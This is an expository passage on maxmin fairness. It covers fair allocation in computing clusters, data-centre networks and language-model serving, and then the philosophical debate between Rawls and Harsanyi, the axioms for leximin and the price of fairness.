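A scheduler can follow the rule without solving equations by starting a task for the user with the smallest dominant share whenever resources are free. In the example, it might start with a task for B, raising B's share to 3/9. It then starts two tasks for A (raising A's share to 4/9), one for B (to 6/9) and one more for A (to 6/9), which uses up the processors. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) replaces this loop with a direct calculation of the final allocation.

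The bottleneck test for networks also applies to DRF. An allocation satisfies DRF exactly when every user needs some fully used resource and has a dominant share at least as large as that of anyone else who needs that resource.

### What the rule guarantees

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give short proofs of four properties that Ghodsi and colleagues had established.

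*No user does worse under DRF than with an equal partition.* If each of *n* users had 1/*n* of every resource, each could reach a dominant share of 1/*n*. DRF can always give every user at least that much. A user's share of any resource is at most their dominant share, so *n* users with dominant shares of 1/*n* never need more of a resource than there is.

*Nobody envies another user's bundle.* A could run more tasks with B's bundle only if B held more of A's dominant resource than A does. B can't, because their dominant shares are equal and B's share of any other resource is no larger than its dominant share. In the example, B's 2 GB would support only half of one of A's tasks.

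Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) hands out resources in the proportions each user needs and stops when one resource runs out. If every user needs that resource, what remains of the others can't help anyone, so one user can gain only if another gets less.

*Nobody gains by lying about their needs.* A false report either lowers the common dominant share or raises it. If A claims to need 3 processors per task instead of 1, the common share falls to 1/2, and A gets 6 GB, enough for 1.5 tasks instead of 3. If A claims to need only half a processor, the common share rises to 4/5, but B then takes 7.2 processors and leaves 1.8, so A can run only 1.8 tasks. In general, when the common share rises, the honest users take more of the resource that runs out under honest reporting, leaving less for the liar.

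Cluster users do game their schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran empty loops to raise their measured utilization.

The proofs assume that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and can run a fraction of a task. *Dependency-Aware Dominant Resource Fairness for Multi-Tenant Multi-Resource Systems* (2026) extends the rule to needs that do not grow in a fixed ratio. The original model also treats the cluster as one large machine, although a free processor on one machine and free memory on another may be useless to a task that needs both. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (2013) addresses this problem.

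Dominant shares can end up unequal when some users need none of a particular resource. Suppose one user needs only processors and two others need only memory. All three dominant shares rise together until they reach one half, at which point the memory runs out. The first user can then take the remaining processors without reducing what the others get, and ends with a dominant share of 1. Parkes and colleagues show that DRF keeps its four properties if it continues in rounds like this, and that no group of users can all benefit by lying.

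Indivisible tasks cause more serious problems. If two users each need a whole processor and there is only one, the scheduler must either leave it idle or make one user envious. Parkes and colleagues propose a method that wastes nothing, gives every user at least the value of an equal split, and limits envy to one task's worth of resources. Users can sometimes gain by lying about their needs, but Parkes and colleagues prove that this is true of every method that wastes nothing and guarantees each user the value of an equal split.

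Another drawback is that adding resources can reduce a user's allocation, as the standard example shows. If the owner doubles the memory to 36 GB, one of A's tasks takes 1/9 of both resources. The processors now run out when both dominant shares reach one half, so B's tasks fall from 2 to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can prevent such losses if it also wastes nothing and guarantees each user at least the value of an equal partition.

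### Rivals to DRF

In a market with equal budgets, A and B would each start with half of everything and trade. A would run 4.09 tasks and B 1.64, with no memory idle. But B could raise its real output to 1.8 tasks by claiming to need 2 GB per task. In this model, the market outcome maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' shares, a rule called *proportional fairness*. Bonald and Roberts prefer this rule to DRF for clusters where jobs arrive and finish at random, and argue from analysis and simulation that protection against lying matters little there.

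*No justified complaints* (2011) objects that DRF counts resources that are not scarce. In its example, two users each receive 40 per cent of a scarce resource and 8 per cent of a plentiful one, while a third receives 20 and 40 per cent. The third user gets half as much of the scarce resource as each of the others because it uses more of the plentiful one, even though 44 per cent of the plentiful one is idle. Splitting the scarce resource equally would reduce that idle share to 20 per cent.

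With *m* resources, DRF can also reduce total utility to about 1/*m* of the maximum, but Parkes and colleagues prove that the same is true of any rule that guarantees each user at least the value of an equal split, prevents envy or ensures that no one gains by lying.

### Traffic between data centres

Cloud companies connect their data centres with private long-distance networks. Every few minutes a central controller collects the demands between pairs of sites and decides how much traffic to send along each permitted path, a task called *traffic engineering*. According to *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), maxmin fairness is the most common objective in production networks.

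Traffic in these networks can split over several paths, so max-min programming can find the exact allocation. Maximising total throughput takes a single linear program, but maxmin fairness takes a sequence of them, because each program needs the rates fixed by the earlier ones. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) report in *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* that exact methods solve nearly as many programs as the network has links.

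Demands change while an exact solver is still running. Bothra and colleagues found that one took about 350 seconds on a large cloud network, and traffic shifted by about 20 per cent in that time. Namyar and colleagues measured the effect of delay on five hours of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose controller works in five-minute windows. A solver that needed two windows instead of one reduced fairness by 20 to 60 per cent and throughput by 10 to 30 per cent.

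Microsoft's earlier system, SWAN, saves time by accepting limited unfairness. Its first linear program caps every flow at a small rate and maximises the total. Each later program doubles the cap and freezes the rates of flows that did not reach the previous cap. Every flow gets between half and twice its maxmin fair rate. If the largest request is 1,000 times the smallest, about ten programs are enough.

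Namyar and colleagues replace this sequence with one program. They divide each flow's rate into bins, such as the first unit, the second unit, the next two and the next four, and give traffic in each bin a much smaller weight than traffic in the bin below. The program then maximises the weighted total. It fills each flow's lower bins before its higher ones, because moving traffic down a bin raises the total without changing the load on any link. If the weights fall steeply enough from bin to bin, it also fills the low bins of poorly served flows before the high bins of others.

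On a link of capacity 10 with requests for 2, 4 and 10 units, these bins give the exact answer, (2, 4, 4). If the capacity is 9, the last three units fall in the same bin, so (2, 4, 3), (2, 3, 4) and the fair (2, 3.5, 3.5) all score the same in the program. Unfairness can occur only within a bin, so the method keeps SWAN's factor-of-two guarantee. Giving each flow its own weight based on its rank would remove this unfairness too. But with 1,000 flows and weights that shrink tenfold at each rank, the last weight would be 10⁻⁹⁹⁹, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

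A second method uses no linear programs. It treats each path of a flow as a separate flow, applies weighted water-filling, resets each path's weight to the fraction of the original flow's traffic that the path carried, and repeats. Suppose one flow has a private path of capacity 0.5 and also shares a link of capacity 1 with another flow. The first round gives the two flows 0.83 and 0.67, the second gives them 0.79 and 0.71, and further rounds approach the fair rate of 0.75 each. The method has no worst-case guarantee, but in tests the rates settled within five to ten rounds.

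Under heavy load, the exact solver took 4.3 times as long as SWAN on average. The one-program method was 4.5 times faster than SWAN, and repeated water-filling was 21 times faster. A combination of the two, which uses water-filling to spread the flows evenly across the bins, was the fairest of the new methods and delivered about as much throughput as the exact solver. Microsoft deployed the one-program method on Azure's network, where over a month it ran on average 2.4 times, and up to 5.4 times, faster than its predecessor. In tests on production demands at different loads, its fairness was within 1 per cent of the old system's.

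The GATE system of Bothra and colleagues goes further by using graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of small calculations at once. It gives each link its own copy of the rates of the flows crossing it, so that the links can update their copies in parallel. Penalties for overloaded links and for copies that disagree then bring the rates into line over repeated rounds. The objective is the sum over all flows of

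(*b*^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α),

where *b* is a flow's rate. At α = 0 this measures total throughput, as α approaches 1 it becomes proportional fairness, and as α grows without limit its optimum approaches the maxmin fair allocation. A small increase is worth 2^α times as much to a flow with rate 1 as to a flow with rate 2, or 1,024 times as much when α is 10. GATE starts at α = 0 and raises it until the rates stop changing.

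On the large network, GATE reached 95 per cent of the fair allocation in about 0.9 seconds. SWAN and the methods of Namyar and colleagues took 4 to 10 times as long to reach similar quality, and the exact solver took about 400 times as long. When Bothra and colleagues allowed for changes in traffic during the calculation, the exact solver lost 14 per cent and did worse than GATE. On a network of 11 nodes, however, GATE was slower than one of the methods of Namyar and colleagues, taking 0.10 seconds rather than 0.03, because the overhead of each round outweighed the gain from parallel work.

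These fairness scores are averages over flows, which is an odd way to judge a rule meant for the worst-off. GATE's score is the average fraction of their fair rates that flows receive, so it could be 95 per cent even if one flow in twenty received nothing. GATE converges to the fair allocation if it runs long enough, but the 0.9-second figure comes from stopping it early. The one-program method's factor-of-two guarantee is weaker on average but covers every flow.

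### Requests to language models

A server that runs a large language model processes requests from many clients together in a *batch*. It reads each request and generates the answer one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. Servers usually admit requests in order of arrival, so a client who floods the queue delays everyone else. Many providers therefore limit each client's requests per minute, but this means rejecting requests even when the server has spare capacity.

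*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapts fair queueing to language model serving. Counting requests would favour clients who send long ones, so the method equalises clients' weighted token counts, usually giving output tokens a larger weight than input tokens because they take more work. It can't use fair queueing's finishing numbers because the length of an answer is unknown until the model has produced it.

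The *virtual token counter* keeps a running total of the service each client has received. When there is room in the batch, the server admits a request from the waiting client with the lowest total. It adds an amount for the input to that total at once, and an amount for each output token as the model generates it. When a client returns after a quiet period, the server raises the client's total, if it is lower, to the lowest total among the clients already waiting. Without this step, a client could save up unused service and later crowd out the others.

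Sheng and colleagues prove that if two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive during it differs by at most

2 · max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*),

where *w*ₚ and *w*_q are the weights of input and output tokens, *L* is the longest permitted input and *M* is the number of tokens the batch can hold. The reason is simple when output tokens cost more. The server admits only the client with the lowest total, so a client can get ahead only through requests already in the batch, which cost at most *w*_q*M*. Service over a period is the growth of a client's total, so two clients' service can differ by no more than the gap between their totals at the start plus the gap at the end.

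In the main experiments, *M* was 10,000 and *w*_q was 2, which gives a bound of 40,000 weighted tokens, or about 52 requests with 256 input and 256 output tokens each. The bound does not grow with time, so a gap of this size is large over a minute but negligible over a day. No method that keeps the batch full and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a gap smaller than half this bound.

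Sheng and colleagues also ran a test with 27 clients, replaying ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. The service gap in the table is the total amount by which clients fell behind the best-served client, not counting any shortfall that arose because a client asked for less.

| Method | Average service gap | Largest service gap | Tokens per second |
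|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Limit of 5 requests per minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests per minute | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 30 requests per minute | 309 | 694 | 747 |
| Virtual token counter | 252 | 368 | 779 |

The strictest limit produced the smallest gaps, but it did so by rejecting so many requests that throughput fell by more than half. The counter halved the largest gap without reducing throughput.

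Later papers disagree about what a server should equalise. *Equinox* (2025) keeps one counter for tokens and waiting time and another for hardware use, and reports up to 1.3 times the throughput of the virtual token counter and 60 per cent less waiting for the first token. *FairBatching* (2025) tracks whether each request is meeting its own speed target. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) proves that its fair scheduler achieves at least three quarters of the optimal throughput if it can predict answer lengths exactly, and that this bound falls as the predictions get worse.

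Equal service over time can still mean a long wait. Sheng and colleagues bound the delay for a client with nothing waiting or running, but the bound grows with the number of clients. With 27 clients and a server that never falls below 1,000 weighted tokens per second, the bound is over 17 minutes. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, tested a light client alongside a heavy one. The light client waited 3.2 seconds for a first token under their own system, FairInference, and 28 times as long under the virtual token counter.

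FairInference guarantees that a token a client would have received after *d* seconds with a private 1/*n* of the server will arrive within *d* + δ seconds on the shared one, where the operator chooses δ. The system estimates *d* from a model of the server's performance, sets a deadline for every token and gives priority to the clients closest to their deadlines. It also reserves memory where necessary, so that a heavy client can't force the server to discard and recompute a light client's stored work. Like the first guarantee of DRF, this one compares sharing with an equal partition, but it protects only clients who use less than their fair share. Setting δ to zero would amount to dividing the server into fixed parts, which would bring back the idle capacity that sharing was meant to avoid.

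## Why should the worst-off come first?

Maxmin fairness puts a small gain for the worst-off ahead of any loss to people who are better off. Engineers' reasons for using it, such as equal treatment and protection against users who flood a switch, do not explain why the worst-off should have this priority. John Rawls gave the best-known moral argument for such a priority, which he developed for the basic institutions of a society. Economists have a different argument, which derives leximin from axioms.

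### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles free and equal people would choose for their society if nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage. They make this choice in the *original position*, an imaginary meeting behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, values, attitude to risk or generation. Each wants as many *primary goods* as possible, which are things such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth that help with almost any plan of life. They take no interest in each other's welfare, so the veil, rather than generosity, has to make the result fair.

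In Rawls's hypothetical meeting, nobody knows anything that sets them apart, so the same arguments convince everybody and nobody has a basis for bargaining. Rawls can therefore treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. The meeting is meant to exclude arguments that people would make only because they knew, for example, that they were rich and would have to pay a new tax. Rawls also checks the resulting principles against firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and adjusts the set-up or the convictions until the principles and convictions agree.

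Rawls argues that the parties would choose the following principles, given here in the order of priority set out by Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and the right to vote, and these are as extensive as possible.
2. Social and economic inequalities attach only to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.
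3. These inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This is the *difference principle*.

A society may not give up any part of a higher principle for gains under a lower one. For instance, it cannot restrict voting rights to raise the incomes of the poor. The difference principle therefore applies only to arrangements that already secure equal liberties and fair opportunities. It allows some people to earn more than others if the higher pay leads them to produce more and this benefits the least advantaged as much as possible.

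### Maximin as a rule of choice

In decision theory, maximin is the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst outcome is best. Behind the veil, the worst outcome of any social arrangement is being its least advantaged member. Someone who followed maximin would therefore judge arrangements by the position of the least advantaged, as the difference principle does.

Rawls did not recommend the rule for ordinary life. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, lists three features of the original position that, in Rawls's view, make such caution reasonable there:

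- The parties have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in each social position.
- They care much more about securing certain basic interests than about gains beyond that level.
- Some of the principles they could choose might leave those basic interests unprotected.

These conditions support the equal liberties better than they support the difference principle. A society that maximised total welfare might restrict some people's freedom if others gained enough, and the parties have good reason to avoid that risk. But Rawls regarded *restricted utility* as the strongest rival to the difference principle. This principle keeps the liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees everyone a minimum income, and then maximises the average. Its worst outcome is tolerable, so the case for extreme caution is weaker. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference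 Principle*, argues that none of the three conditions justifies using maximin in this comparison.

Maximin as a rule of choice is separate from the difference principle. A person deciding whether to insure a house can use maximin without considering anyone else, while the difference principle compares different people's shares and applies even when everyone knows who will get what. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called them "two very different things" and gave reasons for the difference principle that do not depend on the rule of choice. An objection to the rule therefore removes one argument for the difference principle without refuting it.

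### A test case

Suppose a society of 100 people has two options. In the unequal option, 99 people get 100 and one gets 10. In the equal option, all 100 get 11. The equal option is better under maximin because the worst-off person gets 11 instead of 10. But 99 people each lose 89 so that one can gain 1, and the total falls from 9,910 to 1,100.

If the shares are incomes, the society probably has better options than these. Suppose each of the 99 pays a tax of 1 and collecting it uses up nine tenths of the revenue. The poorest person's income still rises from 10 to 19.9, so the tax is better under maximin than giving everyone 11. Otsuka reports that Rawls relied on a similar point, holding that a society with equal liberties, fair opportunities and transfers from rich to poor would not need to impose large losses on the better-off for tiny gains to the worst-off.

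This reply does not work when people cannot transfer what they receive. A healthy person cannot give a year of life to a sick one, and spare capacity on one network link may be useless to a flow that has to use a different link.

### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) attacks maximin both as a rule of choice and as a principle of distribution. He imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, and the worst outcome of staying is a dull job, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however small the risk of a crash. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when maximising expected utility would give nearly the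 same result.

Harsanyi's main example against the difference principle is a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while common sense favors the patient who would benefit more. In another example, a society must choose between teaching advanced mathematics to a gifted student who longs to learn it and giving a severely disabled person training that would help only slightly.

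Harsanyi had been using a choice made in ignorance of one's own position since 1953, before Rawls published his version. In Harsanyi's model, the chooser has the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* members of society and maximises expected utility. If uᵢ is the utility of person *i*, this means maximising

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / *n*,

which is average utility. When the population is fixed, this is the utilitarian rule. If the numbers in the test case are utilities, the unequal option is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 = 99.1 to the chooser, and the equal option is worth 11.

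Rawls objected to using probabilities that have no evidence behind them. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose you can choose, for free, between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish, and choosing one shows whether you think the candidate's chance of winning is at least or at most one half. Harsanyi argues that someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

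Harsanyi also defended the equal chances on moral grounds, because they give every member's interests the same weight. This argument is more persuasive than the bet, because the parties behind the veil have nothing to base an estimate on. But it makes the model assume a particular view of impartiality, which Rawls could reject.

Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about what utilities measure. In Harsanyi's theory, people reveal their utilities by the risks they take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 attaches at least 1,000 times as much utility to the prize as to the $5. Rawls objected that this measures a taste for gambling, which has no moral importance. Harsanyi answered that people accept bad odds because they want the prize very much, and that how much people want things does matter morally.

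Saving for future generations is another difficulty for the difference principle. If technology will make later generations richer anyway, saving for them transfers resources from the poorer to the richer, so the principle would require no saving. Rawls saw this and changed the set-up, for example by letting the parties care about their descendants. Harsanyi calls the change ad hoc, but admits that the usual utilitarian calculation requires too much saving, sometimes more than half of national income. He thinks more realistic assumptions about utility would correct this.

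### Rawls's replies

Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to a doctor choosing which patient to treat. Harsanyi called this defence inept. A health service that treats hundreds of thousands of people faces the same choice as the doctor, and Harsanyi asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change.

This answer would be decisive if Rawls's point were only about numbers, but he had also limited the theory to the major institutions that shape people's prospects in life. He classed health as a natural good, which these institutions influence but don't directly control. The difference principle compares people by their income, wealth and similar goods, so it doesn't determine which of the two patients is worse off. These limits answer the example, but they also mean that the principle doesn't directly support using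 maximin in medicine.

A deeper reply is that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health later, because the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. Rawls argues that utilitarianism wrongly extends this reasoning to a whole society, where some people bear the costs and others get the benefits (Chung 2022, *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*).

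But the difference principle also makes some people worse off for the benefit of others. In the test case, 99 people lose 89 each. Rawls replies that the better-off depend on everyone's cooperation and had no prior claim to the advantages they got from talent or birth, and that these advantages already compensate them for not having more. This is a reasonable reply to a surgeon who pays high taxes and is still rich. It is much less convincing in the test case, because the equal option leaves the 99 people with no advantage to compensate them.

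Rawls also argued that the parties must choose principles they could live by whatever position they turn out to have. Under utilitarianism, the worst-off may have to accept poorer prospects for their whole lives because others gain more, and Rawls doubted that people could keep such an agreement. Harsanyi made the same kind of objection to the difference principle, under which anyone except the worst-off could complain that their ancestors had voted to deny them a life-saving drug or an education.

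### Would the parties choose the difference principle?

In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) grants Rawls that the parties cannot estimate their chances of being any particular person, but argues that they would still reject the difference principle, because in some cases adopting it is clearly in nobody's interest.

Suppose, in a variant of the test case, that a lottery will decide which of the 100 people gets 10. Each party then has a 99 per cent chance of getting 100, whoever they turn out to be, so they don't need to estimate who they are. If the difference principle applies to what people hold after the draw, it still gives everyone 11. If it applies to people's chances before the draw, it favours the lottery. Gustafsson's argument covers both versions, but Chung (2021) considers the examples contrived and argues in *On Choosing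 the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that they do not show that the parties would reject the principle.

Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, make two other replies. The first is that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. The second is that the original position puts impartiality above rationality by design, and that a correct model of it does lead to the difference principle. But if the requirement of impartiality can override what every party would prefer, the argument rests mainly on that requirement and much less on what self-interested people would choose.

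Chung's 2022 paper challenges Rawls without relying on any particular attitude to risk. It models an economy in which people respond to incentives and finds that, when differences in productive ability are large enough, utilitarianism gives *every* member of society more well-being than Rawls's principles do. Even the worst-off can have less well-being under Rawls's principles because the difference principle maximises their primary goods, not their well-being, and only among arrangements that satisfy the principles Rawls ranks above it.

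### Reciprocity

In a later book, *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls relied mainly on reciprocity to defend the difference principle. The argument starts from an equal division of income and wealth. As taxes fall, productive people have more reason to work, and at first both the better-off and the worse-off gain. Once the worse-off reach their highest possible income, the better-off can gain only if the worse-off lose, so Rawls says society should stop there.

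Otsuka objects that this conclusion depends on moving through the possible tax rates in one direction. Suppose an equal division gives everyone $30,000, the difference principle gives the two groups $50,000 and $75,000, and restricted utility gives them $40,000 and $100,000. Both principles make everyone better off than an equal division does. If society started at the point chosen by restricted utility, moving to the difference principle would also help some people at the expense of others. If the groups are the same size, a person with an equal chance of being in either would expect $70,000 under restricted utility and $62,500 under the difference principle. Otsuka concludes that reciprocity, understood as mutual advantage, supports restricted utility.

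In his own defence of the difference principle, Otsuka compares people's complaints. People who would get $40,000 under restricted utility, $10,000 less than under the difference principle, can ask why they should lose that money so that others can have $100,000 instead of $75,000. Someone choosing behind the veil ignores this complaint because they treat different people's positions as possible outcomes for one person.

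An example adapted from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows the difference. A family with one disabled child and one healthy child can move to the city or to a suburb. The disabled child's well-being would be 10 in the city and 6 in the suburb, and the healthy child's would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb. Otsuka thinks the family should choose the city, because the disabled child is worse off and so has the stronger claim. But if the family has only one child, who is equally likely to be disabled or healthy, it should choose the suburb, because expected well-being is higher there (15.5 instead of 15) and nobody else gains from the child's bad luck.

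The argument becomes harder when different policies make different people worst off. Otsuka imagines a society that can specialise in computing, which rewards mathematical skill, or in industry, which rewards manual skill:

| Economy and principle | Manually skilled | Mathematically skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, difference principle | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Computing, restricted utility | $40,000 | $100,000 |
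| Industry, difference principle | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Industry, restricted utility | $100,000 | $40,000 |

In the first row, the computing economy under the difference principle, the manually skilled get $50,000 and could have had $100,000. In the last row, the industrial economy under restricted utility, the mathematically skilled get $40,000 and could have had $75,000. The manually skilled lose more, but the mathematically skilled have a lower income and are further behind the other group. Otsuka judges that these two complaints together are stronger, and so still favors the difference principle.

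This defence does not justify absolute priority in every case. Otsuka derives the difference principle from the more basic aim of making the largest complaint as small as possible, and accepts that different numbers could favour restricted utility. Under the unequal option in the test case, the worst-off person can complain of having 10 instead of 11 while everyone else has 100. Under the equal option, each of the other 99 people can complain of having 11 instead of 100. Otsuka's account does not require the worst-off person's smaller loss to count for more.

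### Who are the least advantaged?

Rawls meant the difference principle to maximise the average prospects of a group, the least advantaged, rather than to apply leximin to individuals. He also stated a version that works like leximin, improving the position of the worst-off representative first, then the second worst-off, and so on. Both versions compare representative members of groups, so losses and gains within a group can offset each other.

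This can reverse the result of the test case. If the least advantaged are the poorest fifth of the population, their average is 95.5 in the unequal option and 11 in the equal one, so the unequal option is better under the difference principle. The same is true if the group contains only the two poorest people, whose average is 55 in the unequal option and 11 in the equal one.

The result depends on how one defines the group. If it contains everyone with less than twice the lowest share, it includes only the person with 10 in the unequal option, but everybody in the equal option. The group averages are then 10 and 11, so the equal option ranks higher. Several plausible definitions also lead back to something close to leximin if the ranking must not contain cycles, in which one option is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

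Shenoy and Martin offer another interpretation, in which the difference principle requires Pareto efficiency first and then as much equality as possible. They prove that this gives the same result as maximin when there are two groups. With more groups, the proof needs a condition that Rawls calls *chain connection*, under which any gain for the best-off that also raises the worst-off raises every group in between. Without it, the two interpretations can disagree, so concern for the worst-off is different from concern for equality. For example, if the only options are (9, 11, 11) and (10, 10, 1000), both are efficient and the first is far more equal, but maximin picks the second.

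### Deriving leximin from axioms

Economists have argued for leximin without imagining an original position. They start with conditions that a good ranking of utility lists should satisfy and prove that only one ranking satisfies them all. Amartya Sen proposed leximin in 1970 because maximin ignores everyone above the lowest share. In 1976 Peter Hammond showed that leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies three axioms:

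- *Strong Pareto*: a change that helps somebody and harms nobody is an improvement.
- *Anonymity*: it does not matter which person has which share.
- *Hammond equity*: suppose a change affects only two people, and the worse-off one gains while the better-off one loses. If the first is still no better off than the second, the new list is at least as good as the old one.

Hammond equity is the axiom that excludes trade-offs, because it applies regardless of the size of the gain and the loss. In the test case, suppose we start with the unequal option, raise the worst-off person from 10 to 10.01, and lower one of the others from 100 to 11. By Hammond equity, the new list is at least as good. Repeating this with each of the other 98 people leaves the worst-off person with 10.99 and everyone else with 11. Raising 10.99 to 11 harms nobody, so by strong Pareto it is an improvement. The equal option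 is therefore better than the unequal one.

Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable can reject Hammond equity, because every step takes 89 from one person to give 0.01 to another. Economists who study inequality more often use a weaker condition, the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, which applies only when the worse-off person gains exactly as much as the better-off person loses. It favours equality but doesn't lead to leximin.

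In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers derived leximin from the assumption that we can tell who is worse off than whom, but cannot compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. They kept strong Pareto and anonymity, and added *separability*, which means that people whose utility is the same in both options do not affect the ranking. Only leximin and its opposite, which gives absolute priority to the best-off, satisfy these conditions. Leximin is the only rule left if we also require that the best-off not win every conflict.

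In this theorem, the limit on information rules out trade-offs. If the sizes of gains and losses have no meaning, a conflict between a worse-off and a better-off person must always have the same result, whether 0.01 or 89 is at stake.

For example, leximin picks the utilities (4, 5) over (1, 9), while the utilitarian rule picks (1, 9) because its total is 10 instead of 9. Taking the square root of every number does not change who is worse off, so leximin still picks (4, 5). But the total for (1, 9) becomes 4 and the total for (4, 5) becomes about 4.24, so the utilitarian rule now picks (4, 5) too. If we instead add 10 to the first person's utility in both original lists, they become (11, 9) and (14, 5). The gains and losses between the lists are unchanged, so the utilitarian rule still picks the first list, but leximin switches to it. We therefore need to compare people's *levels* of utility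 to use leximin, and their *gains and losses* to use the utilitarian rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers also showed that the utilitarian rule follows if we assume that only gains and losses are comparable.

Harsanyi believed people can compare both. He argued that human preferences follow the same psychological laws, so we can try to imagine having another person's circumstances, history and tastes. He still thought maximin could be a useful approximation in studies of taxation, because it needs less detailed comparisons between people. When shares are data rates or probabilities, they are easy to measure, but deciding whether an extra unit matters equally to everyone is still a moral judgement.

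### Extra weight without absolute priority

*Prioritarianism*, a view associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, lies between the utilitarian rule and leximin. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can still matter more. One way to apply it is to maximise the sum, over all people, of a function that rises more and more slowly as a person's share grows. The GATE system's objective for network traffic has this form when its parameter α is greater than zero, and a higher α gives more weight to the worse-off.

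Lara Buchak gives the worse-off extra weight according to their rank instead of their absolute level. As Chung explains, Buchak accepts Harsanyi's equal chances but allows the parties to be cautious, and proposes that they use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. When there are only two levels of well-being, an option is worth

lower level + *r*(*p*) × (higher level − lower level),

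where *p* is the fraction of people at the higher level. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p* gives the ordinary average. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives more weight to the worse-off, and maximin sets *r*(*p*) to zero whenever anyone is at the lower level.

The table applies these rules to the test case and to Otsuka's comparison of restricted utility with the difference principle, with two groups of equal size.

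| Rule | 99 people get 100 and one gets 10, or all get 11 | $40,000 and $100,000, or $50,000 and $75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 and 10 | $40,000 and $100,000 |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 100 and 10 | $40,000 and $100,000 |
| α = 2 | 100 and 10 | $50,000 and $75,000 |
| Rank-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 100 and 10 | $50,000 and $75,000 |
| Maximin or leximin | All 11 | $50,000 and $75,000 |

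In Otsuka's comparison, the worse-off lose $10,000 so that the better-off can gain $25,000, and moderate extra weight on the worse-off is enough to favour the difference principle. In the test case, the equal option wins only under a far more extreme rule, with α above about 49 or, if rank weights are used, *r*(*p*) equal to about the 448th power of *p*.

The middle position also has problems. There is no obvious way to decide how much extra weight the worse-off should have. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that Buchak's defence depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal chances, which Rawls rejected. Chung adds that prioritarianism still lets gains to some people outweigh losses to others, so the separateness-of-persons objection applies to it too, though less strongly than to utilitarianism. With α = 2, for example, cutting one person's share from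 20 to 10 counts as an improvement if it raises 506 other people from 100 to 101, while under leximin it would not, however many people got that gain.

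## How much total utility does maxmin fairness give up?

In the test case of 100 people, the equal option cuts total utility from 9,910 to 1,100, a loss of 89 per cent. Those numbers served to sharpen a moral disagreement, so they are a poor guide to what the rule usually costs. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced a general measure of the cost. The *price of fairness* is the fraction of the highest possible total utility that a planner gives up by choosing the fair allocation:

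(highest total − fair total) / highest total.

The price of fairness is zero on a single link, because every allocation that fills the link has the same total utility. It is also zero in matching when every match counts equally, as the next section explains. The measure compares two planners who both know all the claimants in advance, so it excludes the utility a planner loses by having to decide before everyone has arrived.

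### The worst case

A party's *maximum share* is the most it could get if the planner cared about nobody else. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is compact and convex and all *n* parties have the same maximum share, the price of maxmin fairness is at most

1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

Under the same conditions, the price of proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares, is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*.

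| Parties | Largest loss, maxmin fairness | Largest loss, proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

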